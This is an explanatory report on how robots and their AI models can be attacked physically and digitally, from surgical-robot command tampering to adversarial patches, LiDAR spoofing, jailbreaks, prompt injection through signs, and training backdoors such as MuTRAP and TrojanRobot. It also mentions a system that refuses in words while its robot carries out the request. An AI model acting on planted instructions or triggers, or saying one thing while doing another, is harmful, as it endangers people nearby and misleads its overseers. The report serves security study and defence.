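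RVSS does not seem to have become standard even among its supporters, since the 2026 study, which had contributors from both companies, used CVSS 3.1. CVSS 4.0, published in 2023, lets people record an effect on human safety but does not require it.

### How manufacturers respond

In 2017 IOActive reported nearly 50 vulnerabilities in robots from several companies. Four of the six manufacturers it contacted replied. Two promised fixes that never came, and one flaw took more than a year to fix. One article concludes that the industry's relationship with security researchers has not materially improved since. A 2026 reply from Hypershell, an exoskeleton manufacturer, supports this view. The company wrote that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports or external security research submissions".

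Manufacturers responded better in other recent cases. Laflamme praised Unitree's security team for responding quickly and received $6,700 in rewards, a year after the company stopped answering Makris and Finisterre. DJI paid a researcher $30,000, according to SlashGear, and was working on a fix before Azdoufal's findings became public, although some security concerns remained. These manufacturers may have learned that cooperating with researchers does them less harm than bad publicity. But the cases are too few to show a trend across the industry.

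If a manufacturer does not respond, researchers have to decide whether to publish anyway. Publication warns owners and pressures the company, but it also informs attackers. Alias Robotics' *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database* describes one compromise, a 90-day deadline for new vulnerabilities. Makris and Finisterre waited about four months before disclosing the Bluetooth flaw, but Makris had already published the shared keys in July, about two months before Unitree announced any fixes.

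Owners cannot always protect themselves in the meantime. Mayoral-Vilches advises people with Unitree robots to connect them only to isolated Wi-Fi networks and disable Bluetooth. But he also told IEEE Spectrum that "you need to hack the robot to secure it for real", which few hospitals, police forces or households can do.

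## How can a break-in turn into physical harm?

Four conditions usually have to be met before a break-in to a robot hurts someone, and full control of the robot's computer does not guarantee all of them. The attacker needs access through a network, a radio link or a socket on the machine. That access must let the attacker influence how the machine moves or what its operator sees. The safety functions that would stop the machine must fail or react too late. Finally, someone must be within the machine's reach.

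Suppose an intruder gets into the warehouse robot's fleet manager and sends the arm on a new path. The separate safety chain should still stop the arm when a worker comes close, and the damage may be limited to a broken crate. If the intruder also changes the scanner's distance limit, the arm may stop too late. Feng and colleagues argue for analysing software and physical parts together because separate assessments can miss attacks that take several steps.

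### Industrial robot controllers

In *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* (2017), Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues examined an ABB IRB140, a six-jointed arm that has to work inside a cage. They assumed an attacker who had no inside knowledge and relied on public manuals and software. This attacker could reach the arm's controller over the factory network or a remote-maintenance link, or by plugging in a device. The researchers found flaws that gave them complete remote control of the computers that run the arm, and they used these flaws to carry out some of the five kinds of attack below. Most of the flaws had fixes by the time they published.

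| What the attacker changes | Possible physical effect |
|---|---|
| Motion control settings | The arm overshoots or pushes too hard |
| The robot's state as shown to the operator | The operator approaches a robot that only looks safe |
| The robot's actual state, such as its operating mode | The arm moves at full speed when the operator expects slow manual mode |
| The robot's program | Products leave the factory with hidden defects |
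| Calibration data | A joint moves unexpectedly when the robot starts |

A false display can be dangerous even if the attacker never tampers with the motors. If the screen shows that the motors are off while the robot is still running its program, the operator may walk within its reach. Accidents with paused robots happen in a similar way, except that here the attacker has caused the misunderstanding deliberately.

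Taking control of the IRB140's main computer was a serious breach, but to hurt someone, the attacker would still have had to get past the safety layer. A separate board made mostly of relays and simple circuits blocks the robot in an emergency, and users cannot reprogram it. The emergency stop button and the switch that the operator must hold down in manual mode are wired to this board. The cage also keeps people away from the arm.

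Newer robots may have less of this protection. On ABB's YuMi, a collaborative arm that works without a cage, the operator chooses between manual and automatic mode on a touchscreen, so an intruder could change the mode in software while the operator stands next to the arm. Some manufacturers have also moved emergency stops into software or onto wireless hand-held controls. Owners also customise safety measures. When Quarta and colleagues surveyed robot specialists, 60 per cent said they had needed to do this, although only 20 people answered.

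An attacker who tampers with a robot's program can injure someone who has never been near the robot. If the robot welds car bodies and the attacker slightly weakens each weld, the victim may be a driver who crashes years later. The robot's safety fence and stop function cannot prevent this, because the robot does nothing dangerous to the people around it.

### Attacks on a surgical robot

Much of the experimental work on surgical robots uses the Raven II, a two-armed research robot that a surgeon controls from a separate console. It is not approved for use on patients. Bonaci, Herron and colleagues (2015), in *To Make a Robot Secure*, placed an attacker on the network between the console and the robot. The robot accepted commands from any source, so the attacker could make it ignore the operator and follow the attacker's commands instead.

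They could also stop the robot with a single message, because its software halts everything if a command would move an arm too fast or outside the permitted area. They kept the robot from restarting properly by sending such commands repeatedly. The safety function worked as designed, but in the middle of an operation it would have left the patient with a robot that nobody could use.

Bonaci and colleagues assumed a surgeon working over the internet or a satellite link, for instance to treat casualties in a disaster area. An attacker would find it harder to intercept messages between the console and the robot in an ordinary hospital, where the console is close to the patient. Authenticating every message would have blocked many of the attacks.

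In *Targeted Attacks on Teleoperated Surgical Robots*, Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues (2016) assumed that the attacker already had malicious software on the Raven II's control computer. The robot's software checks every motor command against fixed limits, but the malicious software altered commands after this check, before they reached the motors. It waited until the operator had pressed the pedal that releases the brakes, because the arms cannot move before then.

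The robot's arms jumped a few millimetres within a few milliseconds, and the emergency stop came only after they had moved. In a few tests, the jump broke the robot's cables. A jump like this could tear tissue if the instruments were inside a patient. The attack slowed each command by only about two millionths of a second, so the operator would not have noticed a delay.

Alemzadeh and colleagues consider access to a surgical robot's control computer "not only feasible but quite probable", citing intrusions into hospital networks and a flaw in the firewall of a commercial surgical robot. These examples make such access plausible, but the experiment assumed the attacker already had it, so it does not measure how often an attacker would gain it. The experiment does show that checking a command is of little use if someone can change it afterwards.

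### Why a small change can be worse than a takeover

A crude takeover is easy to notice. Bonaci and colleagues altered the commands of five volunteers as they moved rubber blocks with the Raven II surgical robot. The volunteers adjusted within about a second and a half, even when the attack completely inverted the arms. A surgeon who sees an arm behave this way can also lift a foot from the pedal and engage the brakes. Changes to the arms' positions were the least noticeable, provided they stayed within the permitted range. One volunteer apparently did not notice the attack, although everyone had been told to expect one.

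Delays are also hard to recognise as an attack, because a poor connection has the same effect. Bonaci and colleagues delayed messages between the console and the robot by varying amounts, mostly a few tenths of a second. They report that the block task took about five times as long on average. The times they list for three participants suggest a larger effect, with the average rising from 46 seconds without a delay to about 310 with one, or nearly seven times as long. The participants were engineering students, and practised surgeons might cope better, but a longer operation is a risk to the patient even if the instruments never slip.

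Calibration attacks work because a robot calculates the position of its tool from the angles of its joints. If someone shifts the calibration of the base joint by half a degree, a tool one metre away will be off by about 9 millimetres (1,000 mm × sin 0.5°). The controller holds the arm in the wrong place because the false measurement matches the intended position, and the operator's screen shows normal values.

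In *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II*, Zhang, Afroze and colleagues (2026) measured how well software can detect false position readings. They added artificial errors to recordings of the RAVEN II robot operating normally, then trained a neural network to tell altered 0.227-second stretches from clean ones. They counted an error as detectable if the network gave an altered stretch a higher suspicion score than a clean one at least 90 per cent of the time.

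A sudden jump was detectable once it reached 0.14 millimetres at the tip of the instrument, but a gradual error only once it reached 1.30 millimetres, more than the 1 millimetre that Zhang and colleagues take as the largest clinically acceptable deviation. The error can grow further if the drift continues. Their figures imply that a joint reading could drift by up to about 0.77 degrees per second without detection. At half a degree per second, the reported tip position would be wrong by roughly 7.5 millimetres after two seconds.

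Even the 0.14 millimetre figure is too optimistic for an operating theatre. The detector makes 15,850 decisions an hour, so a false alarm rate of 1 per cent would interrupt the surgeon about 158 times an hour. When Zhang and colleagues limited false alarms, the detector could not reliably catch any of the three kinds of error they tested. A slower check against an external sensor detected drifts of 0.65 millimetres or more, but an attacker who knew how the check worked could evade it.

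Small changes are not always dangerous. In the 2016 experiments, small errors in the motor commands had no effect on the robot's position unless they lasted longer than 64 milliseconds, because the control loop measured and corrected the deviation. The loop cannot correct an error in its measurements. A surgeon watching the camera image may still notice the problem, but a robot operating autonomously would move according to the false reading.

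### Collisions caused by ordinary requests

An attacker may not need to break in to cause physical harm. In *Not an Accident*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied humanoid robots with safety filters, which are programs that adjust a planned movement if it would lead to a collision. Their attacker is an ordinary user who asks the robot to do something harmless, such as fetch a glass of water, while it is busy with another job. Each task is safe on its own, but the extra task leaves the robot's arm in a position from which the original task ends in a collision.

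This happens because the filters check only the next moment. Suppose a filter intervenes when an arm is 10 centimetres from an obstacle, and the arm can slow down by 2 metres per second every second. At half a metre per second, the arm stops within about 6 centimetres. At one metre per second, it needs 25 centimetres and hits the obstacle, even though the filter worked as designed. The inserted task can cause such a collision by making the arm arrive faster or from a different direction.

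A stricter setting may not help. An arm moving at one metre per second would have to slow down by 5 metres per second every second to stop within 10 centimetres. If the motors cannot do this in the arm's current posture, the filter has no safe command to give. In one case that Bao and colleagues examined, strengthening the response prevented the collision, but strengthening it further made the attack work again. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, describe the general problem that actions that are safe one at a time can add up to an unsafe sequence.

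Bao and colleagues found working attacks against all seven filters they tested and reproduced one for each on a Unitree G1 robot. These robot tests used only its upper body and one stationary obstacle, and no person was within reach. They also positioned the obstacle to make the attack succeed, which a hospital visitor could rarely do. If the distances in the paper are correct, the original movements that counted as safe already passed within 3 millimetres of the obstacle.

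The attacker also has to know the filter and its settings, the layout of the room and the robot's current task. They could learn about the filter by buying the same model of robot and about the room by visiting it. The task is probably harder to predict in a busy hospital than in a restaurant where the robot always carries dishes to the same tables.

With this knowledge, the search program needed about an hour per scenario. It found 1.86 times as many attacks as random guessing, although the paper's abstract claims three times as many. But Bao and colleagues ran this comparison only in scenarios they already knew to be vulnerable. They do not know how common such scenarios are, and they note that many scenarios have no successful attack. Their results show that a safety filter does not guarantee safety, but they do not show that visitors can make any humanoid hit someone.

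### Triton

In 2017, an intrusion at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia came closer than any other outside the laboratory to removing the last protection against an industrial accident. The plant had safety controllers that shut down the process if, for example, the pressure became too high. The security company FireEye, which investigated the intrusion, published an account that December and named the malicious software Triton. The intruders reached the computer that engineers use to program the safety controllers and used it to load their own code into them.

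A check designed to catch random hardware faults exposed the attack and shut down the plant. Each controller runs its program on several processors at once and compares them, so that a single broken processor cannot cause a wrong decision. After the intruders' changes, the code on the processors failed this comparison. The controllers treated the mismatch as a fault and put the plant into its safe state.

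In the Triton attack, intruders reached a plant's safety controllers, but nobody was hurt. FireEye concluded with moderate confidence that the intruders had not meant to stop the plant and were still developing a way to cause physical damage. Even with the safety controllers disabled, harm requires a dangerous condition, such as rising pressure. This can arise by accident, or an attacker can cause it through the ordinary control system. Mechanical protection, such as relief valves, may still prevent an explosion.

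US prosecutors later charged an employee of a Russian research institute over the intrusion. Their indictment, made public in 2022, describes two emergency shutdowns. Julian Gutmanis, who worked on the response to the attack, said in 2019 that the first was mistaken for a mechanical fault. The plant restarted with the intruders still in its network, and investigators found the malicious software only after the second shutdown, about two months later.

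### Damaged equipment and unavailable hospitals

Stuxnet showed that malicious software can destroy machinery. It attacked industrial controllers and, as Bonaci and colleagues note, is widely blamed for ruining a significant part of Iran's nuclear centrifuges. Quarta and colleagues mention a 2014 attack on a German steel mill that left operators unable to shut down a blast furnace. In both cases, the attackers influenced a physical process in ways that the plant's protection did not prevent, and the reported damage was to equipment, not people.

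Ransomware, which locks computers until the owner pays, can harm people without moving any machine. In June 2024 it disabled the systems of Synnovis, a company that analyses blood tests for several London hospitals. King's College Hospital confirmed a year later that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption. The hospital's investigation found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack. This connects an attack to a death much more directly than any of the robot experiments do, though it does not prove that the patient would otherwise have survived.

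Ransomware that disabled a surgical robot mid-operation could force the surgeon to switch suddenly to a non-robotic technique, as system errors already do. The attacker may only want money and know nothing about the patient, so the attack doesn't require the precise timing that Alemzadeh and colleagues needed.

### Why is the record so thin?

None of the experiments and incidents described here includes a confirmed injury from a deliberate attack on a robot, though such injuries may have occurred. To illustrate what an attack could do to a patient, Alemzadeh and colleagues had to cite accidents in which surgical robots moved unexpectedly because of faults or human error.

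One possible explanation is that these attacks are difficult and bring the attacker little. An intruder has to understand a particular machine, get past its safety functions and act while someone is close enough to be hurt. Criminals can make money more easily by locking a company's files. The Triton intruders had the skill to reprogram safety controllers but still exposed themselves by triggering a shutdown. Quarta and colleagues write that only 22 of the 295 incidents reported to the US response team for industrial control systems in 2015 reached the core of critical control systems.

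The other explanation is that attacks happen but are mistaken for malfunctions. *Safety critical CPS Attacks*, a text on computer systems that control physical processes, notes that altered commands or measurements can leave few traces if they look legitimate. Alemzadeh and colleagues make the same point about surgical robots, where torn tissue or a sudden stop already has many innocent explanations. People may also not look for an attack. More than half of the specialists Quarta and colleagues surveyed did not consider an attack realistic, and 76 per cent had never had a professional security assessment.

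The first explanation is more convincing for large disasters, because an explosion or a fleet of out-of-control robots would attract investigators with the time and money to look for tampering. The second is more plausible for a single crushed hand or a botched operation, which may never get such an investigation. Triton partly supports both. The attack was hard enough that the attackers failed, but it also shut down the entire plant, and engineers at first mistook the shutdown for an ordinary fault.

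## How can an AI model be misled through its inputs or its training?

An attacker usually has to break into a computer to falsify a joint's position reading or rewrite a safety controller's program. But a learned component's output depends on its training data, sensor data and instructions, and an attacker may be able to change any of these without compromising any computer on the robot. The robot's ordinary software then carries out the wrong decision as it would any other.

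### Why a tiny change can flip the answer

A network that misses a crouching worker makes an accidental error. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose to cause an error, often so slightly that a person would not notice. Let x be a camera image, y the correct label and f the network. The loss L(f(x), y) is the error that training reduces. The attacker leaves the network alone and looks for the change δ to the image that makes the loss as large as possible:

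maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The bound ε keeps the change small, for instance by letting each pixel value move by at most 1 per cent of its range. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer, such as "crate", minimises the loss for that answer instead.

Small changes to an image can have large effects because they add up across many numbers. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colours contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose changing each one by 0.01 shifts the network's raw number for "person" by 0.00005. If the attacker chooses every change to lower that raw number, the shifts add up to about 7.5. Random camera noise of the same size raises it about as often as it lowers it, so the shifts mostly cancel, typically leaving about 0.02. If "person" starts at 6 and "crate" stays at 1, the attack lowers "person" to −1.5. With only these two labels, the score for "crate" rises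 from under 1 per cent to about 92 per cent. Real networks are less regular, but the example shows why a detector can pass every test with noisy images and still be easy to attack.

An attacker with a copy of the model, which researchers call white-box access, can calculate whether to raise or lower each input value. A black-box attacker has no copy and must either try many inputs and watch the results, or prepare the change on a similar model and hope it also works on the target. Of the 29 attacks on camera-based perception that Li and colleagues list in their survey, 20 assume white-box access.

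### Patches in the physical world

An attacker who can't alter a camera's data can alter the scene in front of the camera, for example by adding a printed patch. People can usually see the patch, so keeping it small matters more than keeping it faint. The patch also has to work at angles, distances and lighting conditions that the attacker doesn't control, so attackers look for the pattern that gives the highest average model loss over many simulated combinations of them.

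If a camera covers 60 degrees and the network receives an image 224 pixels wide, a 10-centimetre printed patch is about 19 pixels wide at one metre but only about 4 at five metres. Seen from 60 degrees to the side, it appears half as wide. Printing changes the colours, sunlight washes them out, and the robot's own gripper may cover part of the pattern. A patch on a workbench under a fixed camera is much easier to design than one that has to work on a moving car's camera from all distances.

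Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 96 papers on robots that run on large general-purpose models. They report that even a small patch can make vision-language-action models (VLAs) fail at many more of their tasks, in both digital and physical tests. In one of the studies behind this finding, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) designed patches to transfer between models, so an attacker does not need a copy of the robot's VLA. But Gong and colleagues warn that researchers have not systematically measured how much success drops between simulation and real hardware, and that results from one robot may not hold for another camera or controller.

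These studies mostly count failed tasks. A robot that misses a cup and one that sweeps the cup into someone's lap have both failed, but only the second might injure anyone. Some attacks have a more specific effect. Gong and colleagues describe one in which a specially patterned umbrella draws a person-following drone closer to the attacker than it should come.

### False signals for laser scanners

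An attacker can also feed false signals to a sensor. The model may then work correctly but on wrong measurements. A laser scanner, for example, measures distance by timing the reflection of a light pulse. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, and the pulse has to go out and back, so a false pulse that arrives one nanosecond early makes an object appear about 15 centimetres too close. Interference can also hide the real reflections, which makes the object disappear from the scan.

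Sato and colleagues tested LiDAR spoofing on a moving car in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle at High Speed and Long Distance* (2025). Their equipment automatically tracked the car's scanner and aimed a laser at it from up to 110 metres away. With the car driving at 60 kilometres per hour, they removed an object from the scan at least 96 per cent of the time until the car was within about 20 metres. That is the car's braking distance, so a driver relying on this scanner alone would have had no room left to stop.

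The researchers used their own test vehicle, and a robotaxi company's car might still detect the obstacle with its cameras or radar. The attacker also needs specialised equipment, a clear line of sight and some knowledge of the scanner's timing. Still, the test is evidence against the common objection that such attacks work only on a stationary scanner in a laboratory.

A patch that hides a worker from the warehouse robot's camera does not affect the separate safety scanner, but an attacker who aims false signals at that scanner would be attacking the stop function itself.

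### Instructions from the wrong source

A language model receives its owner's safety rules, the user's request and any other text it reads as one sequence. Ma and colleagues trace many attacks to the lack of strict isolation between these parts. The model has learned from examples to follow the rules over anything that contradicts them, but it doesn't always do so, and the right wording can make it break them.

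In a jailbreak, the attacker talks to the model directly and gets it to ignore its safety rules. Robey and colleagues did this to real robots, including a Unitree Go2 robot dog, in a peer-reviewed study presented at a robotics conference in 2025. Gong and colleagues credit them with the first jailbreak of a commercial robot. The security company VicOne puts the success rate at nearly 100 per cent in *Defending the Robotic Brain*.

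A dangerous answer from a chatbot puts people near a robot at risk only if it is also a plan that the robot can carry out. Some attackers therefore search for wording that leads to executable commands. Gong and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which a system refuses a request in words but the robot carries it out anyway. A tester who reads only the model's replies would conclude that the safety rules had worked.

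An attacker can inject a prompt without talking to the robot by putting an instruction where its camera will see it, such as on a sign. The model then treats the instruction as a command. In *CHAI* (2025), Burbano and colleagues tested misleading signs on drone and driving tasks and on a real robotic vehicle. In a later study, Li and Chen chose the position and angle of objects with text on them so that the instruction stayed readable as the camera moved.

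Unlike an adversarial patch, such a sign contains ordinary words, so it may work on many models without any calculation. People can also read it, which makes it easier to notice. But a warehouse is full of labels and notices, so few workers would look closely at another.

An attacker can also change the wording of a request. In SABER, a 2026 study by Gong and colleagues, small, plausible edits to an instruction changed the movements a VLA produced. This can happen without any safety rule failing, because the edited instruction may look harmless.

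Public demonstrations on robot dogs are easy to mistake for evidence of prompt injection. VicOne's article about attacks on the "robotic brain" includes a video in which its researchers combine two ordinary software vulnerabilities to take full remote control of a robot dog within 60 seconds. The video supports the findings about missing logins and shared keys, but it does not show that a sign or a spoken sentence can redirect a robot dog. Robey and colleagues' experiments are better evidence for that, at least for speech or text addressed to the robot.

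### Backdoors in models

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model by adding training examples that pair a trigger, such as a rare word or a certain object, with a harmful action. The model learns this connection along with its normal task. Ordinary tests do not contain the trigger, so the model performs well in them.

*BadVLA* (Zhou, Tie and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to VLAs in two stages. The attacker first trains the part of the network that processes images so that a scene with a small visual trigger produces very different internal numbers from the same scene without it. The attacker then freezes this part and uses only clean data to train the part that produces movements, which preserves the robot's normal performance. Gong and colleagues rate the attack as highly effective, but BadVLA is not among the studies they cite for real-world tests, so the rating presumably reflects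 simulation. VicOne writes that the trigger makes the robot carry out a predefined malicious sequence, but neither stage seems to train the network on a particular harmful movement, so the trigger more likely disrupts the robot's movements than directs them.

Backdoors have also worked on real robot arms. In *TrojanRobot*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024) show cases in which the robot swaps the two objects in an instruction. When the user asks it to put rubbish in the bin, it tries to put the bin in the rubbish. The same swap turns a request to move a board to a person into a command to move the person to the board.

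A 2026 study called INFUSE designed a backdoor to survive a company's attempts to remove it by training the model further on its own data. According to VicOne, another study used everyday objects that would not look suspicious, such as a coffee mug, to trigger a backdoor and succeeded 97 per cent of the time.

### The Binghamton kitchen robot

The best-known recent example is *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025), which researchers at Binghamton University in New York presented at the robotics conference IROS in 2026. *MuTRAP* attacks language models that write task plans for household robots. Many robots send their requests to a large model on someone else's server, and the attacker can't change that model. But developers often adapt such a model to a particular job with a small set of additional learned numbers, and Al Nahian and colleagues hid the backdoor there. They assumed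 that the attacker either supplies the training data or does the training for the robot's developer.

In most of the experiments, about a tenth of the training data contained triggers. The seven models tested wrote all the steps of the malicious plan in 97.3 to 100 per cent of cases when the request contained a trigger, and behaved correctly at least 99.4 per cent of the time when it did not.

These percentages measure written plans rather than robot movements. When Al Nahian and colleagues ran plans for ordinary tasks in a household simulator, models without a backdoor reached the goal in only 37 to 69 per cent of cases on average, depending on the model. A malicious plan might fail just as often. When a trigger word was added to a request to serve an apple, a real robot arm picked up a toy knife and made a cutting motion on a toy hand. This was a demonstration without a success rate, and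 the headline of Popular Science's *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* makes it sound more alarming. Patel (2026) points out in *Hidden Trigger Words Can Make AI-Controlled Robots Misbehave, Researchers Warn* that the same words would not make an uncompromised robot dangerous.

The attacker also has to get the trigger into a request. Someone who can give the robot orders could ask for something harmful directly, but the robot might refuse, and witnesses would understand the request. A meaningless trigger word at the end of a request for an apple attracts less attention.

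Existing tools look for backdoors by trying to reconstruct the trigger. The Berkman Klein Center's *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) presents such a scanner for language models. Al Nahian and colleagues argue that spreading a backdoor over many triggers makes it harder for these tools to find, but they left tests of defences for later work.

The researchers' figures suggest that having many triggers could also make the backdoor easier to detect. In a version with ten triggers, other words set off the malicious plan in up to 2.5 per cent of cases. At that rate, a tester who added 100 random words to requests, one at a time, would have about a 92 per cent chance of seeing at least one malicious plan. With 20 triggers and a rate of 1.6 per cent, the chance would be about 80 per cent. The tester would have to put the words in the right place, and real test words might behave differently, but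 the check would take little effort. It would have worked even better against triggers that the researchers picked by hand, where other words set off the malicious plan in up to 71.6 per cent of cases.

### Can a second model catch the harmful plan?

The same research group proposed *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), a defence that uses a second language model to judge the plan, regardless of how the attacker produced it. The system first removes objects irrelevant to the plan from the description of the room. The judge then examines one action at a time, and after each safe action another request to a model updates the description. This is meant to catch harm that builds up over several steps. For example, throwing away a box is harmless unless the robot has already put someone's medicine in it.

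To test the judge, Altaweel and colleagues inserted harmful behaviour into copies of 750 harmless household plans. In the hardest cases, at least five harmless steps separated the harmful ones. They compared PROTEA with a simple check in which the judge reads the whole plan once. The table shows the results for three of the six models they used as judges.

| Judge | Harmful plans caught, simple check | Alarms that were false, simple check | Harmful plans caught, PROTEA | Alarms that were false, PROTEA |
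|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 9.8% | 92.4% | 19.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 3.7% | 85.6% | 24.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 7.1% | 94.6% | 31.1% |

With these models, PROTEA caught hardly any more harmful plans and raised far more false alarms. Because the judges looked at one step at a time, they flagged harmless actions, such as the robot approaching a bin or switching on a second light. The other three models had done much worse in the simple check. Llama 3.3 caught 79 per cent of the harmful plans, and Mixtral and Phi-4 caught only about half. PROTEA improved their results substantially, especially on the harder plans.

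Shiqi Zhang, one of the researchers, called the defence "reasonably accurate", according to Popular Science. That is fair for the test, but harmful plans would be rare for a household robot, so most warnings could be false, as with the pump alarms. Owners might then switch the judge off. A plan with 20 actions also needs about 40 requests to a language model, which takes time.

The test did not use plans from the group's own backdoor either. Its six categories of harm include fire, poisoning and damage to property, but not a direct attack on a person, such as cutting a hand. A judge would probably recognise such an attack more easily than a missing medicine box, since lost belongings were the category the models missed most often. The six judges were also more than a year old by the time of the conference, and newer models may do better. The defence also relies on the judge being trustworthy.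 Gong and colleagues warn that a language model guarding another may share its weaknesses, so one attack could get past both.

### Does laboratory success carry over to robots in use?

Patch attacks may be less successful in practice than in published studies, where researchers choose the task, the lighting and the position of the patch. Gong and colleagues also find that most studies use their own test set-ups, which makes success rates hard to compare. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025) tested published attacks on systems in cars on the market. Some worked every time against a particular function, but overall they were much less successful than the original studies suggested. One reason is that many of these cars store a sign once they have recognised it, so an attack that hides a stop sign has to work during the whole approach. This also makes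 it easier to create a false sign, because the car has to recognise it only once.

The usual reply is that robots in use increasingly run on the same models as those in the laboratory. Adnan Siraj Rakin, another of the Binghamton researchers, says in Gadget's *Secret trigger words can make robots dangerous* that many robotics companies do not train their own language models and may end up using one trained by a third party. Li and colleagues likewise say that many systems use the same few networks to process images, so a weakness in one network can affect every robot built on it.

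This reply makes a convincing case that if a robot uses a model anyone can download, attackers can get white-box access and prepare an attack away from the robot. It is less convincing about whether the attack will work. Poor lighting or a patch that is out of view can still make it fail, and a separate safety controller can still intervene. Companies also retrain models for their own robots, which can weaken an attack prepared on the original.

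The access an attacker needs also depends on the route. Among the attacks on the models themselves that Gong and colleagues list, seven of the eight that use instructions need only black-box access, while seven of the eight backdoors need white-box access. Attacks through images vary in the access they need. Instructions therefore look like the most practical route for an outsider. Gong and colleagues call the access that backdoors need restrictive, but someone who trains and publishes a model already has it, and the backdoor can reach robots if a robotics company uses that model.

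### Which weaknesses matter more?

Researchers disagree about whether the model or the system around it deserves more attention. Some treat the robot as a language model with a body and focus on jailbreaks and prompt injection, while others treat it as a conventional machine with a new component and focus on networks, sensors and control. Ma and colleagues think both groups miss a large class of failures that come from how the parts fit together.

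They argue, for example, that a sensible plan can still be physically dangerous, because a sentence such as "clear the area" doesn't specify force, friction or timing. Whether a movement is safe also depends on the situation. A warehouse robot can safely push a crate along an empty shelf, but the same push would crush a worker's hand behind the crate. Neither better security for the language model nor a network password would prevent this.

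Ma and colleagues are right that engineers have to test the whole robot, but their argument mostly explains why accidents happen and why attacks have physical effects. It gives less guidance on what an attacker is most likely to try. Publication counts do not show this either. Gong and colleagues find that research on models and on the robot's internal processing has grown faster than research on suppliers, cloud services and networks, but researchers may simply prefer new problems.

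Many real attacks would use an ordinary security weakness to mislead an AI model. Gong and colleagues describe an experiment in which an attacker sat between a robot vacuum and the language model that controlled it from the cloud. The model was working correctly, but the connection was unprotected, so the attacker could change the messages to hide obstacles from the model or replace its safe answers with unsafe commands.

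For robots already in use, ordinary security flaws are a more urgent problem than attacks that mislead the model. Researchers have confirmed such flaws in many products, and they often give an attacker full control without any need to predict how a model will respond. VicOne describes a weakness in the protection of software updates that could let an intruder install a malicious model through the robot's update function. Making a model resist adversarial patches and trigger words does little good if an intruder can simply replace it. Attacks that mislead the model could become the more urgent problem as more robots take spoken orders and read their surroundings, because a manufacturer can add a missing login with an update, but nobody yet has a comparable repair for a model that cannot reliably tell an instruction from a sign on the wall.

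## When do safety measures and security measures conflict?

Many ordinary security flaws in robots have well-known remedies, such as logins, encryption and updates. On a safety-critical machine, these remedies can create new dangers because they may slow down a person or program that has to act quickly. Safety measures can also help an attacker. *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a locked door, which keeps burglars out but traps people inside during a fire. If the fire alarm unlocks the door, people can escape, but a burglar can set off the alarm to get in.

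### Patching a certified brake controller

Suppose someone finds a security flaw in the computer that controls a car's electronic brakes. Drivers need a fix within days, but Liu, Kulandaivel and colleagues report in *Patchlings* (2026) that updates often require months of revalidation under safety standards such as the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262. Revalidation is needed because the manufacturer's safety evidence applies to only one version of the software, and even a correct fix can slow a program just enough to make the braking task miss its deadline.

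Certification rules can also discourage companies from fixing known flaws. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019), an interview study, found that practitioners expect to recertify a product completely after a major change. It also quotes guidance that a certified security product does not need recertification if it uses a faulty version of OpenSSL, a common encryption library. A company can therefore keep its certificate if it leaves a known flaw in place, but may have to recertify the product if it makes a large repair.

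Liu and colleagues propose building the brake computer so that later patches can affect only a small part of it. Engineers put placeholders in the original software and reserve spare time for each task. A patch runs only at its placeholder and only for the tasks listed in it. It uses part of the spare time, and the computer waits out the rest, so the other tasks still start on time. On a test board, running a patch added less than four millionths of a second of overhead.

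This could reduce the amount of software that engineers have to recheck, but the method depends on correct estimates of how long each task can take. A patch can only keep or skip a whole marked section of code, so some flaws would still require a conventional update. Liu and colleagues designed the method to fit the strictest level of ISO 26262, but they leave certification to manufacturers, who have to certify the whole system from sensors to brakes.

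### Logins in an emergency

An infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. *Standardisation and Certification of the 'Internet of Things'* (Leverett, Clayton and Anderson, 2017) reports that the FDA told hospitals in 2015 to stop using one model, the Hospira Symbiq, a year after a researcher had shown that an attacker could change the dose over Wi-Fi. Requiring a login for commands sent over the network would make such an attack harder without affecting a nurse at the bedside, but requiring one on the pump's own keypad could delay the nurse while a patient receives too much of the drug.

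Infusion pumps are already confusing, and requiring a login would make them harder to use. Leverett and colleagues describe a pump whose keys for raising and lowering the dose are 2 and 0 on some units and 5 and 0 on others with the same model number. They cite research that attributes more avoidable deaths involving medical devices to poor usability than to any other cause. A sensible compromise is to let anyone at the bedside pause the pump but require a login to change the dose remotely.

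Identity checks on factory robots can also lock out a legitimate operator in an emergency. A collaborative robot that checks identity only at the start of a shift will obey anyone who later takes over its terminal. Gleirscher, Johnson and colleagues are therefore studying continuous checks, based for example on how hard a worker pushes the arm (*Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots*, 2020). But a worker shoving the arm away from a trapped colleague would probably push unusually hard, and the robot might then reject that worker. Electrical interference from arc welding could also disrupt wireless badge logins.

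### Machines that stop when in doubt

Suppose a supervisor in the warehouse carries a wireless stop button. The button sends the robot a message ten times a second to confirm that the connection works, and the robot stops if it misses five in a row. If the connection loses 1 per cent of messages at random, the chance of losing any given five in a row is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. At 36,000 messages an hour, the robot would stop by mistake about once in 32 years of constant use. But an attacker who disrupts the radio link for half a second can stop the robot every time.

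Waiting longer before stopping would make the robot harder for an attacker to halt, but it would also keep the robot moving for longer after a real loss of contact. Logins don't solve this problem, because the attacker can halt the robot by blocking messages without sending a valid one. The Vision 60's emergency-stop flaw was easier to fix in principle, because that robot accepted stop commands from anyone on its Wi-Fi.

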